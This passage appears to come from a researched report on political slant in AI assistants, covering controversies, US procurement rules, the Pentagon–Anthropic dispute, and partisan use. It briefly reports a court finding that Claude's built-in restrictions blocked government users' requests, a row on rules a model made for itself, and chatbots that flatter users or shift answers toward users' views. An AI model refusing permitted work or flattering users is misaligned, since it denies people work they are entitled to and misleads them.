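| Claude and Keeper, November 2026 | 14.8% | Rules the model made for itself, says Anthropic | No |

ChatGPT had 24 times as many of these visits as Grok, but Grok caused two international controversies in eight weeks. ChatGPT's episode became public only because a news organization and a security firm uncovered it.

Grok's share of web visits understates its audience because it counts only visits to Grok's own website. The offending posts appeared on X, where people who had never opened Grok could read them. The gap between Grok and ChatGPT was much smaller in Pew's survey of US adults, though ChatGPT still had more than five times as many users. A better measure might be how many people can see a bad answer, since one reply on X can reach more people than thousands of private conversations with ChatGPT.

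A large company may also attract anger because of its other products. Most Americans already used Google to search the web when Gemini drew its strange pictures, and they could reasonably wonder whether the same tuning affected search results. Vance also put "every search" before "every chat". If people are reacting to the size of the company, the stakes can be high even when an assistant has few users, and splitting up the assistant market wouldn't change that.

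A chatbot does seem to need an audience of some size before its answers cause a controversy. When Brookings asked chatbots to rate the two parties from 0 to 100, nearly all of them declined or gave both a 50. Gab's chatbot gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70. This bias was obvious, but it drew far less reaction than Grok did. Gab has far fewer users than X, and it advertises its chatbot as an alternative for conservatives, so its users don't expect neutrality.

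Brookings describes how Democrats became suspicious of technology companies as the companies courted the Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg apologized for "too much censorship" at Meta, Apple's Tim Cook gave the president a plaque with a gold base, and Amazon paid $40 million for a documentary about Melania Trump. Yet Brookings found no sign that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had moved right, so Democrats' suspicion rested on the companies' conduct rather than on a change in the chatbots' answers.

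The Grok episode in July 2025 drew a larger reaction than the one in May, presumably because the posts were worse. Musk still had a role in the government in May, but by July he had left it and fallen out with Trump. This suggests that government ties aren't needed for a strong reaction, though two cases with such different posts can't rule out that they have an effect.

Ties to the companies may matter more for what officials do. The Defense Department signed with xAI within a week of the Hitler posts. Vance exempted Musk, whose SpaceX is a major government contractor, and used Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon, as his example. Modi's government threatened Google over a sentence about Modi. In all three cases, officials treated an assistant's conduct much as we would expect given their other dealings with the company or their own interest in the answer.

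Musk's prominence clearly helped make Grok's failures news. He posts constantly and had said publicly that he would change Grok's answers, so people knew whom to blame. But very few people could have named anyone responsible for Gemini's images, which also caused a major controversy. A famous owner probably makes a controversy bigger and more personal, but a controversy can start without one.

The strangeness of the answers fits the pattern of controversies better. The Gemini images and the "white genocide" replies were bizarre, and a single screenshot was enough to show that something had gone wrong. A modest, consistent slant across thousands of answers about voter ID is much harder to get angry about, because no single answer proves it. So people who learn about AI bias from controversies will hear mostly about glitches, which companies fix within days, and much less about ordinary defaults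 that could matter more to an election.

The Modi answer was not bizarre, yet it brought a faster official response than any of the others. A powerful person had a direct interest in it. Controversies probably arise either from an output so odd that everybody notices it or from an ordinary answer about someone who can retaliate.

Market share may still affect which failures become known. NPR tested ChatGPT, and an editor who can test only one assistant will usually pick the one most readers use. Assistants with fewer users could have the same fault and go unnoticed.

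Market concentration may also affect effort more than anger. Writing an angry post takes almost no effort, whereas somebody built a network of 37 websites and wrote the articles for them. The contest model is about this kind of substantial effort, and the website network is the best example of it here, though it was the quietest of these episodes. The builders had reason to care about an assistant that millions of voters use. But the sites can also reach people through ordinary search, and nobody knows whether the builders had chatbots in mind.

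All these comparisons rest on episodes that became famous, so they can't show how often similar outputs cause no trouble. If a hundred equally strange answers went unnoticed for every one that spread, that one may have spread by luck, or because of who happened to be online that day. No record exists of disputes that never started, or of complaints a company settled quietly before a reporter heard about them. Press coverage is patchy even for prominent events. Semblen found that only 10 of the 37 national outlets it tracks had carried Vance's speech by the following day.

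A better study could start from NewsGuard's audit, in which seven assistants were open to the same fault at the same time. A researcher could count the complaints about each one and compare those counts with the assistants' market shares and their owners' fame and government contracts. Because this design starts from the fault instead of the scandal, it would include the assistants that nobody complained about.

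## Government documents: how states act on defaults

Officials can complain about an assistant, as Vance did, but they can also buy it, investigate its maker or pass a law about what it tells people. The US federal government has mostly used its power as a buyer. Between July 2025 and October 2026, it issued four main documents on political slant in the AI models it pays for, the last three of which carry out the first.

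### Four documents on what the government buys

The first document, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It tells agencies to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars a model from favoring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find them.

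The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, whose director supplied them in December. Memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeated the two principles almost word for word but dropped the phrase "such as DEI".

The memo requires agencies to request four things from a vendor: its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can also ask for system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. It can ask what the developer changed to comply with any government other than the federal one, whether that means Chinese censorship rules or a Colorado or California law.

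The memo does not require models to reach a particular score. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law firm's summary, notes that the memo bars no particular model and only requires information. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo's example of a bias test strengthens the first criticism. The memo suggests comparing a model's responses to pairs of political prompts, as Anthropic does with Claude, but such a test reveals little about default behavior.

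Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, told its contracting staff how to put the principles into new solicitations and orders.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that other agencies buy through, took longer to settle on contract language. The law firm Baker Botts describes GSA's March 2026 draft as allowing the government to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", regardless of the vendor's safety policies. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, says that GSA later removed a provision requiring AI systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes".

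A revised draft in June drew more than 75 comments (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). A coalition of contractors wrote that companies offering somebody else's model generally can't "guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything those models do, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. The complaint is reasonable whether or not one agrees with the principles. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with every provision, even though it can't negotiate the terms on which it gets the model.

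GSA's final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy and objectivity. But the government can run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

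On October 20, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials a memo on the same two principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance is mandatory but staff can adapt the wording. Officials get three templates: one for choosing which documents to demand, one with instructions for bidders and one with contract language. M-26-04 exempts national security systems, so the templates probably matter most for ordinary office software.

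Between the order and the GSA clause, the government changed what it looks at when it judges a vendor:

| Document | What officials judge | What the vendor risks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Whether the developer meant to build in partisan judgments | Losing the contract and paying to remove the model |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | The vendor's documents, sometimes including its own bias tests | Losing the contract if it refuses to correct a violation |
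| GSA clause, October 2026 | The vendor's efforts and the model's answers | Suspension at any time, and removal costs up to 25% of the order's value |

Most audits find that assistants lean left, but much of that lean may come from training without a political aim. A developer who didn't intend the lean wouldn't violate the order's ban on intentional bias, but GSA's tests could still detect it. So although critics welcomed the GSA clause as milder, more models might violate it than the order, depending on what the testers count as ideological.

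### A way out through the user

The order allows partisan judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Because of the words "prompted by", a federal employee who asks for the best case against voter ID laws can have it, however one-sided it is. In the contest model, protecting requests in this way reduces the prize.

"Readily accessible" seems to refer to disclosure. The order, as published in the Federal Register, requires the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specification or evaluations. Read literally, this would let a company build an openly progressive or openly conservative model, say so where users can easily see it, and sell it to the government. The result would be external pluralism, with each model's leaning labeled. The administration might not read the order so permissively, since it put "woke AI"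 in the title.

Disclosure does less than user choice to settle the dispute. In an experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, people who noticed that a model was slanted seemed to be influenced as much as people who didn't. Disclosure also gives critics something to attack. When xAI published Grok's prompts, outsiders could read the line about politically incorrect claims, which was good for accountability but didn't calm the critics.

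The exception works best when the person reading the answer can also see or change the instructions. On a public website, an agency may write the instructions while citizens read the answers. M-26-04 lets agencies demand more documents about public-facing models, but the vendor gives those documents to the agency. People who care about what other people's assistants say get little from either part of the exception.

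### How far the rules reach

The order says that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work when private customers use them. GSA's clause is similarly limited and doesn't cover ChatGPT on a voter's phone. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when the government buys a chatbot, or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, but not when a contractor uses AI only in its internal systems.

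A company might still change its consumer assistant, because maintaining one model is cheaper than maintaining two. Whether it does probably depends on where the slant comes from. Adding a system prompt for federal users costs almost nothing and doesn't change anyone else's answers. Removing a slant that came from training costs more, so a company that did it for the government would have good reason to use the retrained model everywhere. But companies do maintain separate models for big enough customers, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov for national security work.

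So far the order has had little visible effect on ordinary defaults. OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias evaluations in the months after it, possibly in response, but both companies were also facing public criticism. When Schaul tested the models in June 2026, eleven months after the order, most of GPT-5.5's answers still gave only left-leaning arguments. However, his test would have missed any change that OpenAI made only in ChatGPT's own instructions.

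### Who decides what is neutral

The administration's case starts with public money. A government that buys a research tool for its employees can reasonably insist that it be accurate, and an analyst who asks about voter ID laws shouldn't get a one-sided argument. The order supports this with anecdotes about unnamed models. One changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers and the Pope in images, and another would not produce content celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other groups. A third produced an answer that users shouldn't misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The audits are better evidence, especially the survey in which Democrats also saw a left slant in most companies' models.

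Critics reply that the order itself takes a side. It calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and defines it to include critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. It has no matching list of right-wing ideas. Some of the listed concepts are also partly factual. Many experiments have tested whether employers treat identical résumés differently depending on the applicant's name. A model that reported the results accurately would be truth-seeking, but an official could say it incorporated a forbidden concept.

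The final GSA clause reduces this problem but does not remove it. In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees less opportunity for "political weaponization" than in earlier drafts, though he thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law scholar quoted in the title, says the changes show how unworkable the original requirement was.

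The critics' best argument is that the people in office decide what counts as neutral. A Democratic administration could leave GSA's clause unchanged and decide that doubts about climate science are "unsolicited ideological content". Both parties changed their minds about the Fairness Doctrine once they saw whom it helped, and the same could happen here. M-26-04 does at least expire in December 2027, unless the budget director extends it.

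Neither the order nor M-26-04 requires a standard based on equal approval. Such a standard would be harder for one party to capture, because ordinary people from both sides would judge the answers.

### Attorneys general and state laws

Two weeks before Trump signed the order, Missouri's attorney general at the time, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Someone had asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and some had put Trump last. Bailey, a Republican, suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers by presenting opinion as fact, and he demanded internal records. Microsoft received a letter even though, according to press reports, its Copilot had declined to rank the presidents, which is supposed to be the safe default.

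That December, 42 attorneys general from both parties wrote to AI companies about chatbots that flatter users and encourage their delusions. Republicans and Democrats can agree on this issue much more easily than on how to rank presidents.

On December 11, 2025, the same day as M-26-04, Trump signed an order aimed at stopping states from making their own AI rules. GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* quotes his complaint in the order about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The order set up a task force to sue states. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides such laws.

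The order's main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. It said the law might force models to give false results in order to avoid different effects on different groups. But the law applied to decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, not conversations, so it's a poor example of a state changing what a chatbot tells people.

Bailey wanted to use a state law against deceiving consumers to challenge companies' answers, and the White House wanted to use a federal one to challenge states' rules. Both needed someone to decide which answers were truthful, which revives the original dispute on questions like how to rank presidents. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. If Congress or the courts canceled the states' rules, camps that now have to watch fifty legislatures could concentrate on Washington.

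### Buying speech and regulating it

The First Amendment probably limits what either level of government can require. The closest Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts for more analysis, but the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that a state can't interfere just to get a better balance of views.

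In a brief supporting Anthropic, the free speech group FIRE (2026) argues that the same protection covers a developer's choices about what its model says. FIRE filed the brief with groups including the libertarian Cato Institute and the progressive Chamber of Progress. They quote the Court's warning against letting government change private speech to suit "its own conception of speech nirvana".

If FIRE is right, courts would probably strike down a law requiring every assistant to give both sides on voter ID, as the Supreme Court did with Florida's law on newspaper replies in 1974. But the Court hasn't decided whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a platform's decision still expresses a human view when AI makes it. The majority also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior, which an assistant that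 mirrors its user's politics resembles in some ways. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech.

A government has much more freedom when it is the customer. It doesn't have to buy a product it dislikes, and it can specify what it wants. But it can't use its money to control what a supplier says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made American groups adopt an official position against prostitution to get federal money for fighting AIDS. In 1996, in a case brought by a Kansas trash hauler, it held that the First Amendment can protect a contractor who loses government business for criticizing officials.

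GSA's clause is therefore fairly safe from challenge as long as it covers only the models the government uses. It would be much easier to challenge if it also required vendors to keep their consumer assistants neutral.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed what the military could do with Claude. The dispute wasn't about Claude's political answers, but it raised the questions of who sets a model's limits and when a government is punishing a supplier rather than just choosing one.

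According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the law to be the only limit. Anthropic replied that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

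On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On February 27, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The ban on contractors shows how government purchasing power could affect the consumer market. Many large companies sell to the Pentagon, so a developer that can't deal with any of them loses ordinary customers as well as military ones. Trump used the word "woke" even though neither of the disputed restrictions had anything to do with DEI or slanted answers.

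On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another vendor. A month later, in a separate challenge under another procurement law, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision to exclude Claude by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Cir. 2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

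The two courts also viewed Claude's built-in limits differently. The D.C. Circuit treated the fact that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" as evidence of a security risk, and said these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin looked at one incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that the two military restrictions existed only in the contract and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

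If the D.C. Circuit's reasoning stands, the government can treat the values a developer specifies for its model as part of a security risk. That should worry any company that trains a model to refuse some requests, whatever the company's politics.

Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On November 20, when the request was apparently still pending, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case may well end without settling whether a model's answers are protected speech, since Lin's ruling rests mainly on Anthropic's public statements and the D.C. Circuit's on a contract term.

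### China's single specification

China's government prescribes values for every chatbot offered to the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

A 2024 technical standard requires developers to have at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it shouldn't. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set includes questions on China's political system, history and national image, so a company can't comply by avoiding politics altogether, as American radio stations could under the Fairness Doctrine. But the model has to give approved answers, whereas the Fairness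 Doctrine called for contrasting views.

China has registered hundreds of AI services, and their makers compete hard on price and ability. But one government sets the rules for all of them, so control over their political defaults is highly concentrated. Counting vendors would therefore give a misleading picture of who decides what assistants there say about Taiwan.

The American order is far less restrictive. It covers only what the government buys, lets vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their judgments, and doesn't stop anyone from offering a progressive chatbot to the public. Companies that think officials have gone too far can also sue, and Anthropic won one of its two cases. Chinese rules also affect answers about American disputes less than one might expect. Americans who rated DeepSeek's answers to political questions in 2025 found them about neutral, presumably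 because Beijing has no official position on issues such as American voter ID laws.

### Concentration fell while official action grew

If people fight harder over defaults because a few assistants dominate, official action should ease when concentration falls. The HHI for web visits fell by about 40 percent between May 2025 and April 2026, then leveled off. But over roughly the same period, the US government, which had no rule about slant in chatbots, issued an order, a budget office memo and several drafts of a contract clause. The final clause and the Pentagon's memo followed in October 2026.

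This counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which the politics calm down soon after the leading assistant loses market share. But other things changed too. Trump returned to office in January 2025 determined to remove DEI from the whole government, and he would probably have signed something like the July order however many big assistants there were. The number of people using assistants also grew quickly, so the stakes may have risen even as ChatGPT's share fell.

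Counting documents also exaggerates how much official action grew. The main decision was the July 2025 order, which Trump signed when concentration was still near its peak, and the later documents carry it out. Their language on ideology became milder. The budget office dropped "such as DEI", and GSA dropped most of the references to the principles. If official action is measured by how strongly it condemned particular ideas, it arguably peaked with concentration and then declined.

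The market may also have changed too little for a fair test. In October 2026 it was still as concentrated as a market split evenly among about two and a half companies. In the contest model, the fight takes more resources when the market is split among a few providers, so a rise in official action is unsurprising. A purchasing rule also takes about as much work to write for three vendors as for thirty.

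## Observed use: switching assistants and changing settings

A user who dislikes an assistant's politics can switch to a rival or tell the assistant to answer differently. Both options have existed for years, so the argument's fourth link, that spreading control would calm the fight, depends partly on how many people use them.

### Do people choose assistants by party?

The clearest sign of a partisan split comes from a May 2026 survey of 68 people who work on political campaigns. According to Anchor Change, a newsletter by Katie Harbath, one of the survey's organizers, 82 percent of the Democrats used Claude, compared with 58 percent of the Republicans. ChatGPT was more popular with the Republicans, 74 percent of whom used it, compared with 43 percent of the Democrats. Of the 18 people who used Grok, 14 were Republicans and one was a Democrat.

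The sample was small. The published percentages fit a group of 28 Democrats and 31 Republicans, so 82 percent of the Democrats would be 23 people. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports that a group of newsletter authors and consultants ran the survey online. People who volunteer for such a survey are probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

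A larger survey contradicts the result for ChatGPT. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports a March survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants.

| People surveyed | ChatGPT, Dem. / Rep. | Claude, Dem. / Rep. | Grok, Dem. / Rep. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 campaign professionals, May 2026 | 43% / 74% | 82% / 58% | 1 person / 14 people |
| 213 political consultants, March 2026 | 77% / 67% | 45% / 34% | 5% / 25% |

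With about 96 consultants from each party, gaps of 10 or 11 points could easily be chance, but the 20-point gap for Grok is too large to be easily explained that way. Both surveys show that Republican professionals are much more likely to use Grok, while the other partisan differences remain uncertain.

Even the real gaps may have little to do with slant. Among the consultants, Copilot use was 17 points higher for Republicans than for Democrats, though Copilot has no reputation as a conservative product. The two parties' staff also use AI for different work. In Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, a follow-up on the same 68 people, 61 percent of Republicans generated images, video or audio, compared with 25 percent of Democrats. ChatGPT and Grok both have image generators that would suit that work. Employers also make some of the choices. The Democratic National Committee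 bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini because it works well with the committee's existing tools, an official told Axios (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026).

If people choose assistants by party, campaign staff should be among the first to do it, because they think about politics all day. The general public is much less split. In *From I've Heard of That to I Use It* (2025), a survey by the market-research firm EMI, 56 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days. The platforms ranked in the same order whatever people's politics. EMI buys its respondents from several suppliers, and ChatGPT use ranged from 36 to 71 percent depending on the supplier, so a five-point gap between the parties means very little. Gottfried and colleagues, whose sample is much better, found that 49 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats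 used any chatbot.

Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do, but the gap seems to come from differences in education and jobs. In Gallup surveys of American workers analyzed in *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans reported using AI frequently in the first quarter of 2026. Among people with the same level of education, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. When the comparison also controlled for occupation and industry, Republicans were slightly more likely to use AI. In an earlier version of the paper, with data to the end of 2025, the gap disappeared after these controls but did not reverse, so the reversal may not be very robust.

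This is good evidence against the idea that Republicans avoid AI because they think it is biased against them. It doesn't settle whether they avoid particular assistants, because the results concern whether people use AI, not which company's. Politics may also influence which jobs people take, in which case comparing people within an occupation hides part of the effect of politics on AI use. But a conservative who became an electrician instead of a professor didn't do so because of how ChatGPT answers political questions.

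Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs about AI may be diverging faster than their behavior. Bloom and Makridis found that through 2025 the two groups were equally afraid of losing their jobs to AI, but that by early 2026 they differed by 4.2 points. In a Harris poll that Axios (2026) reported in May, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. Both results are about AI in general, and neither implies that people will soon choose assistants by party.

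### Openly partisan assistants

Grok is the closest thing to a partisan assistant with a mass audience. In February 2026, slightly more US adults used Grok than Claude, but far more used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

Grok's owner seems to matter more to people than its answers. In Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL*, Americans described AI in their own words, and their opinions of Grok mostly followed what they already thought of Elon Musk. Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* found that many people who hear of Grok don't go on to use it. Active use of Grok rose by 4 points among AI users without a college degree and fell by 7 points among those earning $100,000 or more. Americans without degrees lean Republican, so Grok's audience could become more Republican even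 if nobody picked it for political reasons.

Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search are openly conservative, but there is hardly any public evidence on how many people use them. Pew did not include either among the seven chatbots it asked about, and EMI did not list them. Pollsters sometimes miss a popular product, but they usually ask about the ones they expect people to recognize, so each probably has at most a small fraction of Grok's users.

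One likely reason is that politics is a small part of what people do with an assistant. A newspaper in 1924 sold political news every day, so a Republican reader had a good reason to want a Republican paper. If only about half a percent of someone's conversations are political, an assistant that agrees with them about immigration but writes worse emails is a worse choice.

### The QuitGPT boycott

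The largest known attempt to get people to leave an assistant over politics began in early 2026. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to public records showing that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political group. According to Futurism, the organizers also objected to Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of a recruitment tool powered by ChatGPT. The campaign grew sharply after OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on February 28, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The reported motives all concern OpenAI's conduct, not ChatGPT's answers about politics.

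Figures for the boycott's size vary widely. TechRadar reported 17,000 sign-ups, Futurism reported 700,000 supporters in February, and by early March the figure was 2.5 million. Some coverage said that 2.5 million people had stopped using ChatGPT, but TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* traced the claim to a banner on the campaign's website, which stated only that they "have taken action as part of the boycott". According to the banner, the figure was an estimate based on website signatures, social media shares and app data. As FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains, it combined people who had canceled a subscription with people who had pledged to quit or had only spread the word.

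Claims about cancellations are no better supported. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* repeated a figure of 1.5 million canceled subscriptions in March. In a later interview, *Raving Against the Machine*, an organizer estimated that the campaign had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations and put total participation at 4.5 million. Psst.org, which published the interview, said it hadn't verified either number.

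The organizer also said that ChatGPT uninstalls had risen by almost 600 percent, about twice the original measurement. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that US uninstalls rose 295 percent from February 27 to February 28, to nearly four times the previous day's number. That is a large jump compared with the average daily change of 9 percent over the previous month. But we can't tell from a percentage how many people left. If few people uninstall the app on a normal day, four times as many could still be a small share of all users.

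Lee's figures for active users are more useful. ChatGPT's US app lost 13 percent of its daily users on that Saturday and another 5 percent on the Sunday, but it was down only 2 percent from a week earlier. The weekly comparison is fairer because use may normally dip at weekends. US visits to the website fell more, down 17 percent that Sunday from a week before. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart and overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

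Some of Claude's new users seem to have stayed. Epoch AI, a research group, surveyed US adults with the polling firm Ipsos and found that 3.0 percent had used Claude in the past week in early March, 4.4 percent in mid-March and 4.3 percent in early April. The increase represents about 3.5 million people. But each survey found fewer than a hundred Claude users, and the trend isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of assistants tested. Epoch AI says it can't attribute the rise to any particular event. Claude could have gained users because of the boycott, because of publicity about its dispute with the Pentagon, or because people liked it.

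ChatGPT kept growing. It had more than 900 million weekly users in February, and OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users at the end of July, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports. By December it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg, compared with about 59 million individual and business subscribers in February. If the organizer's figure of 200,000 is right, OpenAI lost about 0.4 percent of its individual subscribers to the boycott.

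Growth might have been faster without the boycott. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. But it missed that target before the boycott became well known, so the boycott can't explain most of the delay.

Switching therefore helped Claude, a small rival, more than it hurt ChatGPT, the market leader, because a few million people make up a much larger share of Claude's users. Companies do pay attention to customers who leave, though, and the organizer says that Sam Altman admitted to staff that he had handled the Pentagon deal badly. A boycott over ChatGPT's answers might get a similar response, but people would first have to notice a slant, which is much harder to see than a $25 million donation.

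### Would sorting calm the fight?

If people did start choosing assistants by party, the optimistic reading is that each side would get a default it likes and care less about the other side's. This is the external pluralism of cities that once had rival partisan newspapers, and it would lower the stakes for each user.

Switching works only if the assistants differ. Most audits found that rivals lean the same way, so a Republican who moves to Grok may still get a left-leaning answer on many subjects. A Democrat who left ChatGPT for Claude during the boycott in March probably expected an assistant closer to their values, but in the Post's test that June, Claude was the more balanced of the two.

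The pessimistic reading is that the choice of assistant becomes a sign of political loyalty. One 27-year-old Democrat told Slingshot's pollsters that OpenAI were "traitors to humanity and Anthropic should get a medal". Once people talk about companies this way, a politician can attack the other side's assistant without annoying many supporters. Trump called Anthropic "woke" before there was any good evidence that its users were mostly Democrats. If users did split by party, such attacks would be less risky for politicians, and each company would have a reason to flatter its remaining customers, just as newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model slant their coverage toward their readers' beliefs when those readers all agree.

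Hostile camps can form more easily than happy pluralism, because companies can acquire opposite reputations while their models give similar answers. There isn't yet enough sorting among the general public to test either reading. If sorting increases, I expect hostility to grow before the models' answers become more varied.

Sorting also wouldn't stop campaigns from caring about other people's assistants. Run for Something, a group that supports young progressive candidates, has built a tool called CampSight that checks chatbots' answers about a candidate every day. It gives the campaign a "GEOScore" and advice on raising it. The campaign wants undecided voters to get a good answer from whichever assistant they use, so in the contest model its weight on assistants outside the default, e, is close to 1.

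### What users can change

People who stay with an assistant can still customize it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all accept standing instructions, which a user writes once and the assistant applies to later conversations. OpenAI introduced them in 2023. In November 2025 it expanded ChatGPT's ready-made personalities to eight, including Professional, Candid and Cynical. These change the tone, and none makes ChatGPT more conservative or more progressive. A user who wants a political slant has to write an instruction for it, such as asking the assistant to answer as a libertarian would.

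Other settings stay fixed. Anthropic's constitution lets users ask Claude for crude language or harsh feedback, but it gives them less freedom than operators. Nobody can switch off Claude's hard limits, such as the ban on helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. OpenAI's Model Spec has similar rules at the top of its chain of command. These limits mostly concern danger, so they still allow many political requests, such as asking either company's assistant for a one-sided essay on voter ID laws.

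Users also can't change the training underneath, which may be why GPT-4o argued one side of Frantzi and colleagues' question about feminism so poorly.

Assistants also adjust to people who never open the settings. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations. This could affect politics. In Timoneda's scripted conversations, several systems changed their answers on abortion after the user had revealed a view. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* observes that popular chatbots present one default personality and hide the choices behind it. Someone whose assistant has adjusted to them may think they are still getting the same answer as everyone else.

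### How many people change a default

The companies don't appear to publish how many users write standing instructions, let alone political ones. The nearest figure is for a different choice, whether to use a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. In August 2025 Altman gave the share of ChatGPT users who used one on a given day. Before GPT-5 came out, when people generally had to select such a model themselves, fewer than 1 percent of free users and 7 percent of Plus subscribers used one. After GPT-5 began making the choice automatically, the figures rose to 7 and 24 percent. Most users, including most paying customers, had not been using a tool that was better for hard questions.

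Users of older software also seem to have mostly kept the default settings. Jared Spool, a usability consultant, collected the settings files of several hundred Microsoft Word users and found that fewer than 5 percent had changed anything. The study was informal and Word is very different from an AI assistant, but this is one of the few attempts to count how many users change their settings.

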